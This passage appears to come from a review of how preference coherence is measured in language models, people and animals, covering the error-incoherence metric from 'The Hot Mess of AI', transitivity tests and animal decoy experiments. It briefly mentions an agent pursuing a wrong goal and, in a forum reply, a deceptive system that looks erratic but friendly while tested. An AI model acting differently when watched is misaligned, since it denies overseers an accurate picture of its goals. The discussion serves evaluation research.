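On multiple-choice questions, error-incoherence depends heavily on how often the model is right. Suppose a model picks the right letter with probability q and otherwise always picks the same wrong one. In the Brier version of the measure, which represents an answer as 1 for the chosen letter and 0 for the rest, the squared bias is 2(1 − q)² and the variance is 2q(1 − q). They add up to 2(1 − q), and dividing the variance by this sum gives an error-incoherence of q on that question.

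Hägele and colleagues mostly report a version based on logarithms of probabilities, and replace zero probabilities with 10⁻¹² because zero has no logarithm. In this version, when a model answers with a single letter, the bias falls to nearly zero as soon as the right letter becomes the model's most common choice.

| Share of attempts that are right | Error-incoherence, Brier version | Error-incoherence, logarithmic version |
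|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.60 | almost 1 |
| 90% | 0.90 | almost 1 |

A larger model that gets a hard question right 40% of the time therefore scores as more incoherent, in either version of the measure, than a smaller one that gets it right 20% of the time. On a set of easy questions, the score can fall instead. Suppose a small model always gets one question in ten wrong in the same way and is right 80% of the time on the other nine. Its incoherence score under the Brier version is 0.51. If a larger model makes the same fixed mistake but is right 98% of the time on the others, most of its remaining error is bias, and its score is 0.15.

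Ordinary gains in accuracy could thus produce the pattern that Hägele and colleagues found, in which incoherence falls with model size on easy questions and rises on hard ones. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes the raw answers and reports that larger models are more consistent by most conventional measures. It overstates the claim of *The Hot Mess of AI*, which it describes as saying that coherence degrades with size. But its reanalysis suggests that the rise on hard questions comes from dividing by the error, not from greater scatter in the answers.

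### Why the measure needs a target

Preferences have no right answer, so a tester who wants to score them this way has to make one up. Suppose the soup taster picks leek over tomato 70% of the time. Her error-incoherence in the Brier version is 0.7 if the tester declares leek correct and 0.3 if the tester declares tomato correct, even though her choices are the same.

For the multiple-choice safety questions, Hägele and colleagues used the answer labelled as aligned as the target. A model that firmly held the opposite view would have an error-incoherence of 0, while one that wavered would score higher. When they let models reply freely instead of choosing from a list, they had no target, so they did not calculate error-incoherence. They reported only how much the replies varied in meaning, which they measured using a program that turns texts into lists of numbers.

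An experimenter can set a target for an animal, for instance by always putting food in the left arm of a maze. A rat that goes left on 70% of its runs then scores 0.7 as well. The rat may sometimes go right to check whether food has turned up there, and the measure counts those runs as errors. The score describes how the rat falls short of the experimenter's target and can't show whether the rat's own preferences are consistent.

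Another commenter under RobertM's post points out that games raise a similar difficulty. Someone who plays rock, paper, scissors well varies her throws at random, so if a tester takes any one throw as correct, much of her error will look like incoherence. The tester would have to judge her strategy over many games.

### Criticism and changes of wording

RobertM mainly objects to the word "incoherence", since a rock would count as perfectly coherent. A model with a tiny bias and a slightly less tiny variance would count as extremely incoherent, and he doesn't see why that should reassure anyone about its goals. A defender of the paper replied that the question is how highly capable systems fail, so rocks are irrelevant. If a capable system had the wrong goal, the defender argued, it would tend to fail in the same way each time, like the game-playing agent that learned to run to the right when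 its trainers wanted it to collect a coin. High variance would then be some evidence against a wrong goal. RobertM answered that a deceptive system could look erratic but friendly while anyone was testing it.

The defender's argument seems sound for tasks that would reveal a wrong goal, but a science exam is not such a task. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a misconception about chemistry, and the measure counts that as bias, just as it would a hidden aim.

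Variance can also mislead, as Graham and colleagues point out, because a perfectly coherent model may give different answers when a question is ambiguous or when it has no preference between the answers. They wrote 175 short, clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers, put each to a model 20 times, and had another language model sort the replies into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Graham and colleagues don't claim this proves the models coherent, because they designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions.

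A co-author of *The Hot Mess of AI* replied to RobertM that "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The co-author also conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, and promised revisions. RobertM quotes the line "scale doesn't imply supercoherence" from the original blog post accompanying the paper. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues instead write that scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent. They now call the measure "error incoherence", describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent, and include a paragraph on the need for well-defined targets. In the summary at the top, they still contrast incoherence with "systematic misalignment", as if all bias were misalignment.

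*The Hot Mess of AI* itself has changed less. A later version uses "error-incoherence" in its appendices, but its abstract keeps "incoherence" and the sentence RobertM criticised, which says that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". The abstract on the website of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, also uses "incoherence". The new term is worse than the old one in the appendix on the 2023 survey, which reverses the coherence ranks and calls the result "error-incoherence", although the six raters were judging goals and self-undermining behaviour and nobody measured variance.

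## Separating random variation from systematic inconsistency

We can't distinguish random variation from inconsistent preferences by the rate of preference cycles, because a cycle can come from errors in following one ranking, from switching between rankings, or from a rule that is itself cyclic.

### Slips, switches and cyclic rules

The soup taster who ranks leek over tomato and tomato over pea, and now and then points at the wrong bowl, is making slips.

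Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give an example of switching between rankings. A doctoral student offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places, 30 times for each pair. She chooses the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place, so her ranking on any one day has no cycle.

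*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes a rule that itself produces cyclic choices. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that the test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' scores differ by more than 3 points, he chooses the one with the higher score. Otherwise, he chooses the one with more experience. Suppose Ann scores 110 and has six years' experience, Bea scores 113 and has four, and Cat scores 116 and has two. He chooses Ann over Bea, Bea over Cat, and Cat over Ann. Tversky calls this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder.

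The majority of the taster's repeated choices between each pair reveals her ranking, which will predict her later choices. This method doesn't help with the adviser, because her majority choices form a cycle even though her preferences on any one day don't. To predict her choices, the tester needs to find out what makes her switch between her three rankings, and a tester who came only on Mondays would see just one of them. More repetitions only make the employer's cycle clearer. A money pump could work on him, but if the adviser paid to move a meeting, she would get the shorter walk she wanted that day.

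The adviser lacks stability, the employer lacks one-time consistency, and the taster has a consistent ranking but follows it unreliably.

### Three conditions on choice probabilities

Researchers try to distinguish random variation from systematic inconsistency by estimating P(x,y), the probability that an entity picks x when it must choose between x and y. They use three conditions.

- Weak stochastic transitivity: if P(x,y) and P(y,z) are both at least 1/2, then P(x,z) is at least 1/2.
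- Strong stochastic transitivity: under the same circumstances, P(x,z) is at least as large as the larger of P(x,y) and P(y,z).
- The triangle condition: P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) is at most 1, whichever options we call x, y and z.

The weak condition requires that majority choices contain no cycle. If a chooser usually picks A over B and B over C, the strong condition also requires them to pick A over C at least as often as they pick A over B or B over C. We would expect this if the choices came from one ranking with equal noise on every option.

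Any mixture of rankings meets the triangle condition. For a single ranking without slips, each probability is 0 or 1, so the sum could exceed 1 only if the ranking put x over y and y over z but not x over z, which no ranking does. The probabilities of a mixture are averages over its rankings, so its sum is an average of sums that are each at most 1.

Suppose someone picks x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% of the time, and x over z 60% of the time. She passes the weak condition, since all three probabilities are above 1/2. But her triangle sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2. If she were switching between rankings, she could rank y over x at most 10% of the time and z over y at most 10% of the time. She would therefore rank x over y and y over z at least 80% of the time, and would have to pick x over z at least that often.

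Suppose someone follows the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy equally often, like the adviser. Each ranking is transitive, but the majority choices form a cycle, as they did with the company's three departments. The triangle sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit.

| Chooser | P(x,y) | P(y,z) | P(x,z) | Weak | Strong | Triangle sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking, slips on 10% of every pair | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Passes | Passes | 0.9 |
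| Equal mixture of xyz, yzx and zxy | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Fails | Fails | 1.0 (passes) |
| The 90–90–60 chooser | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Passes | Fails | 1.2 (fails) |
| Cyclic rule, no slips | 1 | 1 | 0 | Fails | Fails | 2.0 (fails) |

The 90–90–60 chooser might still have a single ranking. If she ranks x over y over z, and slips on 10% of her choices between x and y, 10% between y and z, and 40% between x and z, she will produce these numbers. It would be odd to slip most on the pair that is furthest apart, but the triangle condition alone can't rule it out.

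### Tversky's eight students

Tversky set out to produce reliable cycles in people's choices. He built five gambles, ranging from gamble a, with a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00, to gamble e, with an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step lowered the payoff by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24. He printed the payoffs as numbers but showed the chances only as slices of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. He expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by payoff and between distant ones by the chance of winning, much as the employer does with experience and intelligence.

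Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took part in a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times, with unrelated gambles mixed in so that they wouldn't remember earlier answers. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80%, and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight violated the weak condition, five of them significantly according to Tversky's test. Another student said afterwards that he went by payoff when the gambles were close and by the chance of winning when they were far apart, and he didn't think this could make his preferences intransitive.

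The cycles also depended on how far apart the options were. Tversky gave 36 other students a short version with three sets of gambles. Thirteen showed the cyclic pattern with the original set, but only six did when he doubled the gaps in the chance of winning, and eight did when he cut the gaps in payoff from 25 cents to 10.

Tversky asked whether anyone could be made to cycle reliably. He said his experiments did not address whether human preferences are transitive in general, but many later writers cited them as if they did.

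### The reanalysis by Regenwetter and colleagues

Tversky had assumed that random variation alone couldn't explain violations of the weak condition. The adviser's case shows that it can if the ranking itself varies. Regenwetter and colleagues also point out that Iverson and Falmagne corrected Tversky's significance test in 1985 and found that only one student's violation remained significant. They counted more than 600 citations of Tversky and fewer than 25 of the correction in the 20 years before 2011.

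They tested the triangle condition instead. Five options give 20 triangle inequalities, and choice probabilities satisfy all 20 exactly when some mixture of strict rankings could produce them. The student with the 15% in Tversky's experiment broke six of them. For gambles a, d and e, for example, his sum was 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15, above the limit of 1. But with only 20 choices per pair, someone who met all the conditions could easily have broken them by that much by chance (p = 0.34). Six of the eight students broke at least one inequality, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount.

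Because Tversky had picked students who tended to cycle, Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 students they hadn't screened. Each made 818 choices, including 20 for every pair in three sets of five gambles: Tversky's with the payoffs adjusted for inflation, a set with equal expected values, and a set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Two of the resulting 54 data sets, both from the same student, significantly violated the triangle condition. At a 5% error rate, two or three would do so by chance. The test was reasonably powerful, detecting 76.6% of 1,000 simulated choosers who did not fit any mixture of rankings.

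These results also show that cycle counts can be misleading evidence of systematic inconsistency. In each data set, the researchers grouped the first choice for every pair, then the second, and so on, which gave 200 triples to check for cycles. The student with the two significant violations had cycle rates of 14.5% and 23%. Among the 23 data sets that fitted a mixture of rankings perfectly, one had a cycle rate of 24.5%, about the rate expected from random choice, and others had none.

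Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed a 2001 experiment by Waite on 12 birds and found significant violations in four of them. They found only four significant violations in 107 data sets from experiments on people, but each data set pooled the answers of many participants. A mixture of rankings that fits pooled data may simply describe people who disagree with each other.

### Birnbaum's objection

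Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that there was little evidence for intransitive preferences, but objected that the triangle condition can't detect them reliably. He imagined two people who each answer 100 blocks of questions, choosing once per block between A and B, B and C, and A and C.

| Pattern within a block | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
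| Ranking A, B, C | 33 blocks | 0 |
| Ranking C, A, B | 33 | 0 |
| Ranking B, C, A | 34 | 0 |
| Cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| Cycle: B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 |
| Chooses A over B | 66% | 66% |
| Chooses B over C | 67% | 66% |
| Chooses A over C | 33% | 34% |

The first person never cycles within a block and the second always does, yet their choice proportions are almost identical and both satisfy the triangle condition. A tester who keeps only the proportions can't tell them apart. Nobody can now check Tversky's students for this difference, because the records of their separate choices no longer exist.

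Birnbaum therefore prefers to analyse whole patterns of answers with a true-and-error model. It assumes that a person has one set of true preferences throughout a block, which may or may not be cyclic, and slips on each question independently. The true preferences may change between blocks. To estimate the slips, the tester shows each pair twice within a block. If the person truly prefers x in a share p of blocks and slips on this pair with probability e, then

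P(chooses x both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e².

If e is the chance of a slip, the chance of a changed answer is 2e(1 − e), as in the earlier formula for repeats, so if people change their answer 18% of the time, e is 10%. Each pair has its own e, so the tester doesn't have to assume that slips are equally common for every pair. With three pairs, the tester works out how often each of the eight possible patterns of answers would appear for a given mixture of true preferences and slips.

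In another invented example, a person answers the three questions 200 times and passes the triangle condition, with a sum of 0.99. The cycle A over B, B over C, C over A appears 71 times, but it should appear only about 55 times if the person drew a new ranking for every question. A true-and-error model fits all eight counts almost exactly if the true preference is the cycle in 66% of blocks and the ranking A, C, B in the other 34%. No mixture of rankings with errors fits nearly as well.

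Birnbaum thinks Regenwetter and colleagues' approach can also be too strict, because it allows no slips. If one gamble is better than another in every respect, nobody has a ranking that puts the worse one first, so with enough data, even a small share of choices for the worse gamble would count against every mixture of sensible rankings. But if people change their answer 18% of the time when shown that pair twice, slips alone would lead them to pick the worse gamble 10% of the time.

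The two sides disagree most about whether repeated choices are independent. In the 2011 experiment, three other questions separated consecutive ones from the same set, and the analysis treated every answer as independent. Birnbaum found that 15 of the 18 students answered less consistently between repetitions that were further apart, which suggests that their tastes changed gradually during the session. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, answered that the data pass an established test of independence and that Birnbaum's later tests have unknown false-positive rates. Independence matters because a gradual change from one ranking to another makes choices close together in time more likely to agree, and the significance tests don't account for that.

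The dispute has changed the overall picture of human choice less than one might expect. In 2007, Birnbaum and Gutierrez gave 327 people gambles like Tversky's. Under the true-and-error model, only about 1% had truly cyclic preferences for one set of three gambles. Birnbaum also identified one of the 18 students in the 2011 experiment who showed the same cycle of four gambles in 12 of 20 repetitions, but he grants that this may be due to chance because there are so many sets of four to check.

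### Evidence from response times

Other gambles may give different results. Butler and Pogrebna found frequent cycles in their specially designed lotteries, even after considering explanations that combined rankings with noise. In 2020, Birnbaum reanalysed their data with his true-and-error model and attributed the cycles to mixtures and slips. A response, *Intransitive preferences or choice errors*, accepts the model as a coherent way to test transitivity but notes that other researchers dispute its special status.

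In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times to separate mistakes from systematic inconsistency. People generally decide faster, and make fewer mistakes, when one option is clearly better for them. If mistakes caused most cycles, a cycle should usually include at least one slow choice. In one earlier experiment on lotteries, people's majority choices violated the weak condition in about 20 of 95 possible cycles on average. Every choice was fast for that person in 54% of those violations, and in 90% of the violations in a second experiment.

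This is good evidence against slips, but the adviser would also choose quickly on each of her three days, so fast choices alone don't exclude switching. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore developed a stricter method that combines response times with choice frequencies. They argue that the cycles it identifies can't come from transitive preferences with any kind of noise, or from any distribution over such preferences, and they found a substantial share of such cycles in both data sets. Their conclusion depends on response times tracking how strongly a person prefers one option. The second data set had already been disputed. The original researchers had identified intransitive people with their own index, but Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, objected that the index wasn't based on a model of choice, and reclassified the participants.

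People probably do have cyclic preferences for some options, but the share of cycles that reflect such preferences rather than random variation seems to depend on the gambles and the method of analysis. A raw human cycle rate is best read as an upper limit on the rate of systematic cycles.

### One ranking or several in language models

Researchers can easily collect hundreds of thousands of repeated choices from language models. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) used such data to test whether cycles in models' choices come from random errors around a single ranking. They studied seven models with openly available weights, the largest with 35 billion parameters. In four tasks of 50 items each, the models chose the funnier of two jokes, which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car, the US city with the larger population,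 and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task under four wordings of the prompt, with the options shown in both orders and labelled with random letters.

For each model and task, Chawla and colleagues first fitted a single ranking to the choices as closely as they could. They scored each item by its average share of wins and fitted a curve that converts the gap between two scores into a choice probability. They then used the curve to simulate 1,000 data sets, and measured how far triples in the simulated and real choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. The real choices fell further short than noise around a single ranking would explain. To exclude the effects of wording and order, they repeated the test separately for each combination of prompt and order, and could still reject the single ranking for every model and task.

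The excess varied widely. For OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car, the average triple fell short by about 9 percentage points more than in the simulations. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the excess was 0.02 percentage points, which is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

A chooser with a single ranking can also violate strong stochastic transitivity if some options are noisier than others. Suppose the soup taster's utility has a mean of 3 for leek and 2 for tomato, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the soup of the day has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 4. She picks leek over tomato 92% of the time and tomato over the soup of the day 60%, but leek over the soup of the day only 69%. Chawla and colleagues' curve assumes the same kind of noise for every item. The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted gives each option its own variance,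 so a violation doesn't rule that model out.

### Fitting several rankings at once

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model in which the language model switches. For every question it picks one of up to five sets of strengths, using set k with probability π(k). Within that set it flips a coin with probability α(k), and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry formula. Given set k,

P(x over y) = α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × v(x,k) / (v(x,k) + v(y,k)).

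The effective number of rankings summarises the result. It is 1 if a single ranking accounts for the whole result and 3 if three contribute equally. It ranged from 1.00 to 4.89. In simulations with known answers, the procedure was reliable for up to four rankings but less reliable for five, so the highest values indicate little more than that there were many rankings.

To check that the extra rankings weren't just fitting noise, they held out a fifth of the pairs at a time. In most cases, the mixture predicted the held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did. It improved predictions most for the runaway car and the half-lives, and little or not at all for jokes and populations.

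Switching can't be the whole explanation, though. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the effective number of rankings was 1.00, even though the earlier test had rejected a single ranking for all 28. One of the eight, OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, had among the largest excesses, at almost 8 percentage points. Something other than a mixture, such as a cyclic rule or unequal noise, must explain its choices.

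Even where the mixture fits well, the rankings needn't represent rival values. The 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 seemed to use several rankings of cities by population. Denver is the 19th largest city in the country, but it came third of the 50 in two of the rankings, which had a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the main one. This looks like confusion about Denver, and Chawla and colleagues call it structured confusion. They speak of plural values only for the jokes and the runaway car, where no answer is correct.

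Birnbaum's objection also applies here. Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to the number of times each item won against each other item, and a chooser with cyclic preferences can produce the same counts as one that switches between rankings. They admit that they have no independent evidence for the rankings they inferred. They also could not look at patterns within a block, because they asked about each pair separately, so no run contains answers to all three pairs of a triple. A tester could put the three questions in one conversation, but the first answer might influence the others.

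### When the human is a crowd

The runaway-car task comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people worldwide judged such dilemmas, so Chawla and colleagues could fit the same mixture to human answers. They found three rankings, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The first favors children and pregnant women over executives and criminals, and the second favors doctors, executives and people who obey the law. The mixture for Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking, which resembled the human ranking with the largest weight.

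These results don't show that this model is more coherent about the dilemmas than people are, because the human data measure how much people disagree with each other, while the model's data measure how inconsistent one system is. The human answers are votes pooled from a great many participants, so the three rankings describe the group. If 59% of the voters always followed the first ranking, 26% the second and 15% the third, every voter would be perfectly consistent and the fit would look the same.

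A fair comparison needs repeated choices from individual people. The models' test is too long for a person, since showing 1,225 pairs eight times each requires 9,800 choices. A test with ten dilemma characters would have 45 pairs and, at the same rate, require 360 choices, fewer than half as many as each of Regenwetter's students made. The models could be tested on the same ten characters.

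## How task design, hunger and training affect animal tests

An animal can make hundreds of repeated choices, but nobody can explain the options to it, so it has to learn about each one by trying it. Researchers can infer its preferences only from its choices. The reward is usually food, so the animal eats as it learns, and what it wants may change as it fills up.

### How a tester asks a starling

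In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) trained starlings to peck coloured keys. Each colour stood for an amount of food and a delay before it arrived. In some trials only one key flashed, and the bird pecked it, waited and ate, which taught it what the colour meant. In others, two or three keys flashed together, and the first peck turned the rest off. A minute without food followed every trial. Each treatment lasted 20 sessions, and the researchers analysed only the last five, when nearly all the birds had stable preferences.

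Other tests vary risk or effort. For example, grey jays collecting food to store have chosen between rewards of different sizes placed at different depths inside a tube. A bird probably feels less safe the further in it has to go.

Each extra option requires more training, so many animal tests use only three. That gives a single triple to check for coherence, and random choices will usually pass.

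### Bees, jays and decoys

Several well-known violations of transitivity involve options that differ in two ways. *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (Shafir, 1994) used such options to test whether bees value each option independently or by comparing it with the others available. Tversky's example of an employer who weighs experience against intelligence shows how comparing options can produce cycles of preference. Twelve of the bees made choices consistent with either account, so the evidence that bees compare options comes only from the other bees.

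*Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour* (Bateson, Healy and Hurly, 2002) reports that Shafir's honeybees and the grey jays in Waite's 2001 experiment violated both weak and strong stochastic transitivity. The evidence for the jays is fairly good, since some of it held up when Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed it.

Bateson and colleagues tested hummingbirds with a decoy, an inferior option added to see whether it changes the choice between the others. One artificial flower held 15 microlitres of 40% sugar solution and another held 45 microlitres at 30%. The decoy held 10 microlitres at 35%, so it was worse than the first flower in both volume and concentration. Adding it strengthened the birds' preference for the second flower over the first. In people, a decoy usually increases preference for the option that is better than it in every respect, which here was the first flower.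 Schuck-Paim and colleagues note that researchers usually count a shift in either direction as evidence that animals compare options, which makes that hypothesis hard to refute.

In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) tested slime moulds, which have no brain. According to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, starved moulds chose their favourite of two foods much more often when a third, worse food was present.

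That result violates regularity, the condition that adding an option never raises the share of choices going to an existing one. Any mixture of rankings satisfies regularity, so a violation is evidence against a mixture as well as against a single noisy ranking. Some researchers also apply the constant-ratio rule, which requires the ratio of choices between two options to stay the same when a third appears, but breaking this rule is much weaker evidence of incoherence.

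In *Context-dependent foraging choices in risk-sensitive starlings* (Bateson, 2002), birds chose among a fixed amount of food, a moderately variable amount and a highly variable one. They violated neither transitivity nor regularity, but they preferred their favourite over their second choice more strongly when all three were present. Bateson considers this compatible with comparative judgment. A bird that switches between perfectly good rankings could do the same:

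| Ranking, best to worst | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Fixed, moderate, high | 60% |
| Moderate, fixed, high | 20% |
| High, moderate, fixed | 20% |

When this bird is offered only the fixed and moderate amounts, it picks them in a ratio of 60 to 40. Adding the highly variable option changes the ratio to 60 to 20, even though the bird's preferences stay the same, because it picks the new option only in place of the moderate one.

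Decoys change the choices of some animals but not others, and the effect can depend on how the options differ. Fruit-eating bats have changed their preferences when offered a decoy, while frog-eating bats have ignored a decoy sound. Hummingbirds respond to decoys when flowers differ in nectar but not when they differ in length. Hemingway (2021), who worked with wild bats, writes that the conditions that produce these effects are still poorly understood. In *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment*, Jarvis (2026) claims the first evidence that free-ranging animals respond to a phantom decoy, an attractive option that they can't have.

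### Starlings and monkeys that choose consistently

Starlings have done well on tests with more options. In one experiment, they learned five options that differed only in the delay before food, and in another, six that differed only in the probability of food. Their choices satisfied strong stochastic transitivity, and adding a third option did not change their preferences.

The jays had to trade size against depth, while the starlings compared options along one scale. Starlings following a rule like the employer's would have had no second attribute to switch to, so these results don't show that starlings are more coherent than jays. A fair comparison would give both species both tasks. Even slime moulds reliably take the better of two options that differ in one attribute. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime-mould cognition, points out that they can make most such choices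 by moving towards or away from a stimulus.

The economists Kagel and Battalio and their colleagues ran the first budget tests on animals, using rats. Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos later let capuchin monkeys spend tokens on food. *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects* describes a related experiment in which none of seven capuchins significantly preferred either of two brands at first. After one brand became cheaper, all seven chose it 70 to 98% of the time. This shows that capuchins notice prices, but an animal that always takes the most food per token would do the same.

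Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz used a richer design, in which rhesus monkeys chose between bundles of two liquids. In *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves of Revealed Preference Theory*, two males chose between a fixed bundle and one that the tester varied. The bundles that a monkey liked as much as the fixed one form an indifference curve. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* reports nearly the same task in people, with milkshakes that differed in fat and sugar. Because people and monkeys both drank what they chose, this is one of the few designs that test the two species in almost the same way.

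### What it means that a worm can pass

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and passes a budget test. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* (2023), Katzen, Chung and colleagues clamped single worms at the border between two streams of bacteria, one of which makes worms grow faster. A worm's head swings from side to side, so it can feed in either stream. It swallows by pumping its throat, and the researchers counted the pumps in each stream for 12 minutes. Pumps take the place of money, since a worm can't use the same pump in both streams. Diluting a food is like raising its price, because each pump then brings in fewer bacteria.

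The worms' average choices on seven budgets contained no GARP violations. But a random chooser would pass this test 87% of the time, so the test's power was only 13%. Katzen and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to the worms' choices and used it to predict what they would choose on the 11 budgets that Harbaugh, a co-author, had earlier given to children. Only 6% of random choosers pass that test. The predicted choices passed at least 98% of the time, but the worms themselves were not tested on those budgets.

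No worm faced more than one of the seven budgets, so no single worm could violate GARP, because a violation takes two choices. The researchers instead averaged the choices of 6 to 28 worms at each combination of prices. If every worm had divided its pumps at random, the averages would have been close to half and half, a pattern that satisfies GARP. Averaging therefore makes the test even easier to pass than the 87% suggests.

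The worms weren't choosing at random, though. They spent a larger share of their pumps on the better food as it became relatively cheaper, and moved mostly to the other food when the better one was dilute enough. Katzen and colleagues prove that this response to price is enough to pass any GARP test with two goods. The amount of better food a worm gets is

share of pumps spent on it × amount that all its pumps would buy.

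When two budget lines cross, one of them lets the worm get more of the better food if it spends all its pumps on that food. The amount it actually gets is this maximum times the share of its pumps it spends on the better food, so if that share is also larger on this line, the worm gets more of the better food there. To violate GARP it would have to get less, like the shopper who bought mostly whichever fruit was more expensive. With two goods, a longer chain of violations always contains a direct one, so ruling out direct violations rules out all of them.

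A worm can choose consistently by bending its head further towards the more attractive stream of food. A toy car with two light sensors could also choose consistently by lingering on the brighter side. Katzen and colleagues distinguish this consistency from reasoning. They also don't know what the worm maximises. Its choices don't maximise the amount of food, or of the better food, and they don't fit a simple model of growth. The result is evidence that a small nervous system can produce orderly trade-offs, but it provides very little information about goals.

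*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons* reports a robust preference cycle in the same species, among three odours at carefully chosen doses. A worm's consistency therefore depends on whether the tester offers it bacteria at different densities or pairs of odours, so neither result alone describes the species' consistency.

### Hunger that looks like irrationality

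Schuck-Paim and colleagues suspected that eating caused some apparent decoy effects. They designed two main options and two decoys for their starlings. The last column of the table below includes the one-minute pause after each trial.

| Option | Units of food | Delay | Units per second of delay | Units per minute overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large main option | 5 | 10 s | 0.50 | 4.3 |
| Quick main option | 2 | 4 s | 0.50 | 1.9 |
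| Large decoy | 5 | 20 s | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Quick decoy | 1 | 4 s | 0.25 | 0.9 |

The ratio of food to delay strongly predicts which option a starling picks, and the two decoys have equally poor ratios. But the large decoy provides four times as much food per minute as the quick one, so a bird that trains with the large decoy will be better fed when it chooses in the test.

The researchers first left out the decoys and gave ten birds free food, in the amounts that one decoy or the other would have supplied. The birds preferred the large main option more strongly when they received less free food. Real decoys produced a similar shift in a second group, although it fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). That group also violated regularity in one comparison between treatments. A third group received extra meals so that its total intake was the same whichever decoy was present, and its preferences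 did not shift. Adding a decoy also did not change choices within a treatment, when the birds were equally well fed with and without it.

The last two groups had only six birds each, so a small effect of the decoys themselves could have gone undetected. The free-food experiment is stronger evidence, because it changed preferences without any decoy. Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that hunger explains every violation.

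Hunger may explain part of the hummingbird result. By the study's figures, the two main flowers gave net energy of 82 and 92 joules a second, and the decoy gave 60. Birds that spent about a fifth of their visits on the decoy would usually take in less energy, and a hungrier bird has more reason to prefer the 92-joule flower, as these birds did. In another experiment on grey jays, one group had collected about 62 raisins before the test and the other about 25. The group with fewer raisins was more willing to go deep into a tube for three more, which could be a sensible response to having a smaller store.

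A tester can't easily correct for hunger afterwards, because it doesn't always shift choices in the same direction. These starlings favoured larger, later rewards when food was scarcer, but in some other experiments hungrier animals were more impulsive. It is safer to equalise food intake before the choices, or to vary it deliberately and check whether the inconsistency changes with it.

Hunger can also change how consistent an animal looks. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* tested the same monkeys when they were sated, partly fed and hungry. When sated, one monkey, Ada, produced several cycles among foods such as apple, sweet potato and white bread. This is probably because a full monkey cares little about any of the foods, so they differ little in value to her and small random influences decide more of her choices. Comparing a hungry monkey with a person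 who has just had lunch could therefore make the monkey look more coherent than it would if both were equally hungry.

### What training leaves behind

An animal remembers how good an option was compared with the others it met during training. In *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, birds choosing between two options with equal delays picked the one that had ranked higher in its own training context about 70% of the time. If a tester trains a bird on A with one set of options and on B with another, a preference between A and B may come from how each compared with the other options in its set.

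The way a task is arranged can lead an animal to make a worse choice even when it has learned the odds correctly. Starlings in *Irrational choice and the value of information* preferred an option that signalled early whether food was coming, although it gave food less often than one without a useful signal. They had learned the odds: when the researchers offered the signals side by side, the birds chose the one that meant food was coming over signals with even odds on 83 to 89% of trials, and the one that meant no food on only 4 to 6%. The researchers think starlings value early news because, in the wild, it lets them abandon a hopeless hunt.

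Long practice may also raise scores. In *Risky choice*, three rhesus monkeys made thousands of choices between gambles. These choices tested the independence axiom, under which someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it when both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportions. The monkeys rarely reversed a preference outright, possibly because they knew the gambles so well, but the strength of their preferences often changed. Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys*, found that humans and monkeys made broadly comparable choices on tests of this axiom. When only one species has had months of practice, a difference in scores could reflect training alone.

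### When cycles bring in more food

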